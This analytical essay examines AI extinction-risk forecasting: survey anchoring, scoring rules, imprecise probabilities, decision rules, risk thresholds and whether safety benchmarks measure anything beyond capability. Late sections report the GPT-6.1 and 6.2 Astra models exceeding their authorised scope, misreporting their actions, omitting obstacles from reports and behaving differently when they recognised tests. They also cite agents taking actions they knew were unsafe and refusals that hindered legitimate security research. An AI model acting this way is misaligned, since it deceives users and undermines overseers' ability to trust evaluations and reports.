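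A small change to a survey can produce an error of that size. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop in the AI estimate. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. The lightning example may have pulled the later answers down, or the percentage format may have pushed the earlier ones up, since people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. At least one of the two AI medians must be wrong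 by a factor of several hundred, though people who forecast for a living may be steadier than these members of the public.

Modesty can also cause large errors. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and feels it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. Knowing little about an event is no reason to think its probability is at least 5%.

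Supporters of early estimates recommend dividing the problem into steps, but this has its own dangers. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones is more likely to survive the rest. Small errors also build up. If a forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe requires 11 things to happen and gives each a 91.5% chance, the total is about 38%, but at 85% each it is only 17%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes how a forecaster got about 37.5% from 11 claims, decided that this felt much too high, and adjusted it to 3.38%. A year later the forecaster's answer was 17.42%. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of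 threats from AI that shows which probabilities affect the total most, but users still have to choose the probabilities themselves.

Agreement among forecasters would not necessarily mean they were right. titotal describes how a well-known thinker might say 5% and others might settle near that figure out of deference, until 5% looked like a moderate consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about the tournament. It rewarded people partly for predicting one another's forecasts, a technique called reciprocal scoring, because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay them. Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring in forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. But now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters in a future round could score well by staying close to them, and the estimates might converge without any new evidence.

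Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Prophecy* (2026), a book on prediction, goes further. The Irish Times quotes her view that predictions about AI are all over the place "because we are clueless", and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them. She still thinks the superforecasters' low numbers are probably closer to the truth. That is hard to reconcile with being clueless, unless people who forecast well on ordinary questions also do so on extinction. Even on questions about the near future, the superforecasters' advantage may not be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

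### Can a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that being right about other things isn't enough to make forecasters credible when they can't explain their numbers. For example, being good at forecasting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction of an alien landing credible. They also argue mathematically that a track record can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

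Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always states it. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The two forecast different events, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts each would have to make for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They get about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

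These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions. A forecaster who happens to be asked about many near-certain events will score better than one who is asked about many events with even odds, and this luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor.

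Call the cautious forecaster's floor ε, which here is 0.01. The two forecasters get identical scores on every event with a true probability above ε. On an event with a lower probability p, the perfect forecaster loses ln(ε/p) relative to the cautious one if the event happens, and gains about ε − p if it doesn't. The perfect forecaster's average gain is exactly

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

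Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, this comes to about ε/4. The variance of the gain is also about ε/4, and nearly all of it comes from the rare occasions when an event happens. After n such events, the perfect forecaster's lead will therefore average nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). If the lead roughly follows a normal distribution, there is a 95% chance that it is positive when its average is 1.645 standard deviations:

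nε/4 = 1.645 × √(nε/4), which gives n = 4 × 1.645²/ε ≈ 1,100

Only one event in a hundred falls below the floor, so if the questions are a random mixture, the total is 4 × 1.645²/ε², or about 108,000. The same method works for the Brier score, with 3 in place of 4.

| Which events the two people forecast | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
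| The same events, with any probability | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same events, all below the 1% floor | About 1,100 | About 800 |

The normal distribution is a poor approximation here because only five or six of those 1,100 events are expected to happen. Using the log score's actual distribution raises the requirement to about 1,400 events. All these figures assume that the events are independent.

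A habit of exaggerating small risks could be detected in forecasts of everyday long shots, though Narayanan and Kapoor call it "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament could ask two forecasters the same 1,400 questions about unlikely events, and it would need fewer questions to detect a bigger exaggeration. If someone correctly gives each of 300 long shots a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Long lists of questions have also become easier to answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

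Nobody could collect even 1,100 events for extinction, though. The calculation needs many separate events whose outcomes are already known, including some that happened, and humanity can go extinct only once. A tournament could use coups and earthquakes instead, but it would then test whether someone exaggerates those risks rather than the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection, that skill in one area may not carry over to a very different one, is stronger here than the mathematical objection.

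They also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a person with a wide range in mind has a reason to report a number towards the top of it. For example, if someone thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the middle of that range is about 0.3%, but reporting the mean, about 1.4%, gives the best expected score. The mean is also the right number for working out expected harm, so a government could use it to weigh costs against benefits, but would be misled if it took 1.4% to be the middle of what the forecaster considered plausible.

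### Who has to justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "a forecaster said 10%" is not one. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing powerful AI models openly. The ban would mostly hurt companies and researchers who benefit from open models, and the government would have to explain to them why a speculative risk justified it.

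Large probabilities can lead to strong measures almost automatically. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. It adds that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures compulsory. Much smaller probabilities can have the same effect when the potential loss is huge. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% chance has one of 800,000. If officials can't tell which of those percentages is closer to the truth, the expected toll they calculate will depend mostly on whom they asked.

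Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that estimates may be too high because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low but set these aside because people are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom. They would want to examine those reasons just as closely if anyone demanded restrictions because the risk was low.

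The reasons for low estimates deserve more attention. titotal mentions normalcy bias (the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present) and the wish to avoid frightening information. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that good forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know which set of biases is stronger, but Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about the burden of proof doesn't settle that.

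Narayanan and Kapoor end their 2024 essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. They had promised to argue the point in a later essay, but the objection is valid, if limited. Not knowing whether the chance is 0.01% or 10% is no reason to act as if it were zero.

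In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to be confident that the danger from AI is negligible, and also unreasonable to ignore the danger if it isn't. He thinks that uncertainty about something so important justifies caution and research. His argument doesn't require a precise p(doom), only that we not rule the danger out. This is a good reason to fund research, which restricts nobody's freedom, but a weaker reason to ban open models. A ban has major drawbacks, and people need some idea of the size of the risk to decide whether it justifies them.

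Governments need to justify leaving AI unrestricted, not only restricting it. Véliz observes that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compares the situation to banking before the 2008 financial crisis. People endangered by a company could reasonably object to a government that allows the danger, much as a developer could object to a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that officials should be able to explain the numbers they act on. But officials who leave AI companies alone also owe the public an explanation, and the unreliability of forecasts is only part of it.

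### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor generally support forecasting in numbers. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts about AI, and considers it extremely valuable. They also support forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results or effects on jobs, because these are not unique or extremely rare events, and someone who has predicted several well will probably predict the next one well.

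Their argument applies most strongly to the probability of extinction and is weaker for smaller disasters that people can observe and count. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Over time the project could build a record on the smaller losses, but estimating the largest ones from that record would mean extending a trend far beyond the data, as titotal did with terrorism. Still, the smaller losses matter in themselves. Breakthrough Journal points out that a RAND study of extinction scenarios ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although they could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A government that looked only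 at the probability of extinction would miss that danger.

Forecasts of when alignment will be solved avoid the problem of tiny probabilities, but past research programmes are only a loose comparison, and there is no theory for estimating how much work remains. These forecasts also need an agreed test for "solved", which is hard to write. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but to make the answer checkable, Metaculus had defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to mean much for policy. Any test for solving alignment that is precise enough to score a forecast would probably also leave out much of what people are worried about.

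The argument mostly doesn't apply to indicator forecasts if there are enough past values to learn from, but these forecasts can still be accurate and irrelevant. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their total might have been exactly right, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A forecast of how often next year's models will fail a safety test could go wrong in the same way if the real danger came from something the test didn't cover.

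Estimates of how much a policy changes the risk of extinction are the weakest, because they compare two such probabilities, one with the policy and one without it. A reader of the 2024 essay explained why the second is hard to define. For an asteroid, "without the policy" means that nobody tries to deflect it. AI, however, would not exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. It is unclear how much of that work to exclude when imagining a world without safety policy. AI systems that make forecasts may not help much yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

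The objection applies to effect estimates about AI, not to all effect estimates. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value calculations for biological risks. They cite a 2019 report, published before Covid, that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Past pandemics provide data for that kind of estimate.

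They also limit their objection to public policy, and say that forecasts of extinction may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. This makes sense for their argument about legitimacy, since a foundation that gives away its own money doesn't owe the public the same justification as a government that bans something. But their argument about reliability applies to private decision-makers too, because an estimate of extinction risk that is too poorly founded to inform a minister can't help a foundation choose between two grants either.

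## Ranges, scenarios and thresholds in place of single numbers

A minister or a foundation that distrusts every published figure for AI risk may still know roughly how large the risk is. For example, they may be confident that a new model has between a 1% and a 20% chance of causing a serious failure, but have no good reason to pick a number within that range. Some people think they should use that knowledge without reducing it to a single number. They could give ranges, test their plans against several possible futures, or decide in advance which test results they will act on.

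### When the odds are unknown

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker who can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what proportion will, faces risk and can treat the loss as an ordinary business cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can find enough similar events to work out a proportion, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. Under his definitions, most of what people call AI risk is uncertainty.

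Scott Alexander would give a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias the same 50% chance of heads. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people treat known and unknown odds differently. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If people can bet on either red or black, many choose red. If they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins under either bet. These people seem to be choosing whichever bet has known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

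This may be a mistake, or it may show that a single probability leaves out something people reasonably care about. The philosopher James Joyce defends the second view in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). He represents a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, which we can picture as a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of one-third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two-thirds. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view about the rest. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability.

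Joyce thinks exact probabilities commit people to more than they know. To get 50% for a coin with an unknown bias, people usually treat every possible bias as equally likely. That assumption implies a 17 in 101 chance of getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, very slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for such an exact belief.

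Adam Elga, also a philosopher, objects in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one straight after the other. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever happens.

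If you give the event a probability p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the second is worth 25p − 10. The first is worth taking when p is below 0.6 and the second when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one condition, so nobody with a single probability would turn down both bets. But if your range runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. Under many accounts of imprecise probability, you would be allowed to refuse either bet, so you could refuse both and miss the certain $5 from taking both.

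One reply is that you should judge the bets together, since you know both are coming. Taking both is better than taking neither under every probability in your range, so you can rule out refusing both. Elga answers that if you turn down the first bet, you must accept the second because of that earlier choice, even though it doesn't change what the second bet pays. That is a little odd, but people often stick to plans because of earlier choices, and it seems a smaller fault than making up a probability.

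Elga's example is also a warning to funders who consider projects one at a time. If one project helps only when dangerous AI arrives soon and another only when it arrives late, each may look doubtful alone even when funding both is clearly worthwhile.

### Choosing with a range

Suppose a company can release a model now or delay it (all figures are invented). Delaying causes a loss of 1 unit but removes the risk of a failure that would cause a loss of 20. If the company releases now, the probability of that failure is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.20. The expected loss from releasing is 20 times the probability, so the two options are equal when the probability is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05.

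| Option | Cost if probability is 0.01 | Cost if 0.03 | Cost if 0.20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning from the worst case favors delaying, because the highest expected cost is 4 for releasing and 1 for delaying. Another method, the minimax regret rule, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best alternative. Delaying costs 0.8 more than releasing if the probability is 0.01, and releasing costs 3 more than delaying if it is 0.20, so this rule also favors delaying.

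If an adviser reported a single estimate of 0.03, the company would release the model, because 0.6 is less than 1. It would not learn that the adviser thought 0.20 was possible, or that the decision depended on whether the true value was above or below 0.05.

The two rules can give different answers. If the top of the range were 0.08, the loss from releasing could reach 1.6, so worst-case reasoning would still favour delay. But the largest regret would be 0.6 from releasing and 0.8 from delaying, so minimax regret would favour release. In a simple choice like this one, minimax regret always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, which is 0.105 in the original example and 0.045 in the changed one. Worst-case reasoning depends only on the top of the range, so anyone who can persuade the company to raise that figure can decide the outcome.

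The result also depends on how much delay reduces the risk. If delay only halved the risk, the break-even probability would double to 0.10. Both rules would still favour delay, but the regrets would be almost equal, at 0.9 for delaying and 1 for releasing.

### Averages that disagree

A company could instead reduce its range to an average, but its decision could depend on which average it chose. Suppose the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.01 and 0.20. The geometric mean is then about 0.045, which favours release, while the ordinary mean is about 0.063, which favours delay.

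The choice made a much bigger difference in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022). Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AGI to cause a catastrophe. The steps were based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and one was that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive to use. Multiplying the average probabilities for the six steps gives a risk of 18.7%.

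Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the results, which was only 1.6%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

The results are so low because a low answer reduces the product by more than a high answer can offset. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% bring the risk down to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% cannot raise it. If one in ten answers to each question were as low as 10% (a proportion invented for illustration), 47% of the simulations would include at least one such answer.

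The geometric mean drew the most criticism because it understates the total risk, as the simulations show. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%. Or suppose a coin toss decides whether a house has a 1% or a 49% chance of burning down. The chance of a fire is 25%, but Bates's method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 9%. An insurer who set premiums at 9% of the cover would lose money on average.

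The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was 9.65%, well below 18.7%. The mean of many independent random products should be close to the product of the means, but the six "average" answers behind the 18.7% were geometric means of odds, which were higher than ordinary averages would have been. The same survey therefore produced 18.7%, 9.65% and 1.6%, depending on how and when Bates averaged the answers.

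A geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine several people's guesses about one quantity, but it is a bad way to calculate the chance of harm when the spread represents different ways the world might be. The spread here comes from disagreement among survey respondents, so it isn't clear which case applies. The result also depends on treating catastrophe as a chain of steps. If any one of several separate routes could lead to catastrophe, high answers would dominate the result instead.

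Bates didn't want readers to dwell on the 1.6% and thought that any average would mislead them. An average may describe no real case, as with the average number of legs per person, which is slightly below two. Bates argued that if we might be in either a low-risk world or a high-risk one, we should put more effort into finding out which. The survey results suggested starting with whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, because this question accounted for almost all of the difference between the overall estimates of the self-described experts and those of all respondents. The average probability that such an AI would go on to disempower humanity permanently was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the self-described experts.

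That suggestion is useful whichever average is right. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest for ideas that might change a major funder's views on AI. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Plans that work tolerably in many futures

Robust decision making is a way to use scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use computer models to test possible plans across a very large number of futures. They look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They aim to find a plan that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better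 in any given future. People consider probabilities only late in the process, when they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for them to prefer a different plan.

This process can reveal options that nobody had included at first. In the earlier example, suppose the company could also release the model to a small group of customers and watch them closely. The restrictions cost 0.4, and a failure would then cost 5 instead of 20. The expected cost of this limited release is 0.45 if the probability of failure is 0.01 and 1.4 if it is 0.20. It has the lowest expected cost of the three options for any probability between about 0.027 and 0.12, and its largest regret is 0.4, half that of delaying. Someone who cares only about the worst case would still delay, since delaying costs 1 and the limited release has an expected cost of up to 1.4.

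In September 2026 OpenAI took this kind of middle course with its model GPT-6 Astra. It planned to release the model widely but at first limit its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

Robust decision making requires a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Water planners can simulate thousands of droughts because they understand how rain fills a reservoir. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI, so analysts would have to invent much of the simulation. They also could not test a plan against a failure they hadn't thought of. The method is easier to use for narrower questions, such as how well a safeguard would withstand different kinds of attack.

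### Deciding in advance what is too dangerous

A company can also wait for evidence, as long as it has decided what evidence would make it act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe the harm may be. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Estimating risk is more direct, but the estimates are still very unreliable.

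Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The limits vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

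AI companies can't simply adopt the aviation figure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that alignment has no comparable accident statistics, no well-defined list of ways to fail, and no stable conditions. He takes a more general principle from aviation, that people should demand stronger evidence of safety when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse.

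If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system meets the aviation standard, a failure rate below one in a billion, would therefore take about three billion clean trials. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if none of them had gone wrong, the test could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 18,000, and only for tasks like those in the simulation.

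Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm and estimate how capable a model could become before the risk passed that limit. It could then test for the capability, which is much easier than estimating the risk of every new model. The researchers found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid much less attention to how likely that harm was. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, the researchers want companies to treat them as one consideration among several.

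OpenAI was still using capability thresholds in 2026. A model can reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them in well-defended real systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reached it in November. In one internal test, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing through flaws in Chrome and its underlying engine in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

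OpenAI released all of these models with extra safeguards. For the GPT-6.2 models, these included stricter refusals of risky requests, which the company admits hinder some legitimate security research. Crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold determines how the company releases a model but doesn't necessarily prevent the release. A threshold also works only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's reviewers couldn't tell with confidence when they examined Anthropic's models, even with private data.

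### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI did stop one release in 2026 because of how the model behaved. On 28 September, it announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

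OpenAI made this decision by comparing a model it had built with an earlier one and finding that the new model was worse in ways that mattered to users. It didn't need a p(doom) or a date for solving alignment, and it could repeat the tests after making changes. It still had to judge that bad test results would mean trouble in use, but that takes much less extrapolation than forecasting human extinction.

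OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company describes the model's results on most alignment evaluations as similar to GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had given two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and one was how that model reported on its work. The press report on GPT-6.1 Astra didn't name the evaluations that model had done badly in, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

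The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and the safety problem to get harder, and so thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. If models behave better when they notice a test, a company could keep the same threshold and still release models that are less safe.

### The probabilities that remain

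Anyone who chooses a threshold, a list of scenarios or a range has made some judgement about what is likely. The range in the earlier example had exact ends, and the company might find it as hard to justify an end of 0.20 rather than 0.25 as to justify a single estimate. Minimax regret turned out to be equivalent to using the midpoint of that range. Analysts who test a plan against thousands of futures leave out many others because they consider them too unlikely. Jain told reporters that safety always involves a trade-off, and nobody can make that trade-off without some idea of how much harm a misbehaving model might do.

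The objection is correct, but the hidden judgement can be much easier to make than a precise forecast. If the company's range ran from 0.06 to 0.20, delay would be the better choice whichever number was right. If it ran from 0.01 to 0.20, the company would know that its evidence did not settle the matter and that the choice depended on how cautious it wanted to be. It could then look for evidence about whether the probability was above 0.05, which may be easier to find than evidence for an exact figure.

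A company could also publish the estimates behind its thresholds so that others could challenge them. It would then have a reason to make the estimates low, since low estimates would let it release more capable models. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. Whoever combined those estimates could easily treat connected steps as independent, the mistake Nate Silver made with Trump's nomination.

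## Whether safety progress can be measured at all

A company that sets a threshold and a forecaster who predicts next year's failure rate both need a quantity that can be measured later. AI researchers have many such quantities, because every benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) produces a number. People have already forecast one of these numbers, the accuracy of image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them. It is less clear whether the numbers have much to do with safety.

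Social scientists call this the problem of construct validity. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or intelligence, and a test of it is valid to the extent that the scores reflect it. The scores should agree with those from other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). If a new test of honesty ranks AI models in the same order as a mathematics exam does, it is probably measuring ability.

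*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BBQ, a common test of social bias. A model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong: Maria, John, or "not answerable". A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The researchers found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. AI companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

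### Why nobody can tell when alignment is solved

A benchmark score comes from an agreed test, but the test may miss what people care about. "Alignment solved" is closer to what they care about, but there is no agreed test for it. Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody has settled what an AI system should be aligned with. The target could be a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. People also disagree with one another and change their minds, sometimes because of the AI systems they use.

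Judging systems by their consequences doesn't help much. Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have done what its developers wanted. If Transformers later caused terrible harm, we would have to reclassify it as misaligned, and there is no obvious date after which its classification would be final.

Großmann also cites proofs that no finite number of observations can certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of situations. He concludes that alignment can't be solved once and for all. The proofs still leave room for measurement. Regulators, for example, limit how often an aircraft may fail, even though nobody tests it in every possible storm. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. A forecaster could therefore replace "alignment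 solved by 2037" with a date by which a system will stay below a stated failure rate in stated conditions.

A few clear failures are enough to show that alignment has not been solved, but no period without incidents, however long, would prove that it has. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that alignment has not been solved and points to recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing.

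### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. The group, led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

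| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
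| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table correlate more strongly with capability than capability benchmarks usually do with each other. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability and computing power. A company could improve its results on these just by training a bigger model and present the improvement as safety work, which the researchers call safetywashing.

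WMDP's correlation with capability follows almost automatically from the scoring, because a model loses marks for every dangerous question it answers correctly, and models that know more in general also know more about biology. A high correlation can also be good for users. If models avoid misconceptions better as they become more capable, users get more truthful models, whether or not safety research caused the improvement. A government that wants to know how truthful next year's models will be can use TruthfulQA, and can probably forecast the scores from the trend in capability, but a funder can't use them to tell whether safety research is making progress.

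The contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI matters more for anyone worried about strong AI. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms in ETHICS but tended to behave worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. Benchmarks for agents show a similar gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of these benchmarks. In several of them, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

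Even the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge one another, can mislead people comparing AI models, because it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between models' Brier scores and their accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but if we score each answer as right or wrong, their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. The score is fine for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but for comparing different models, the researchers recommend a measure of calibration error alone, which had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

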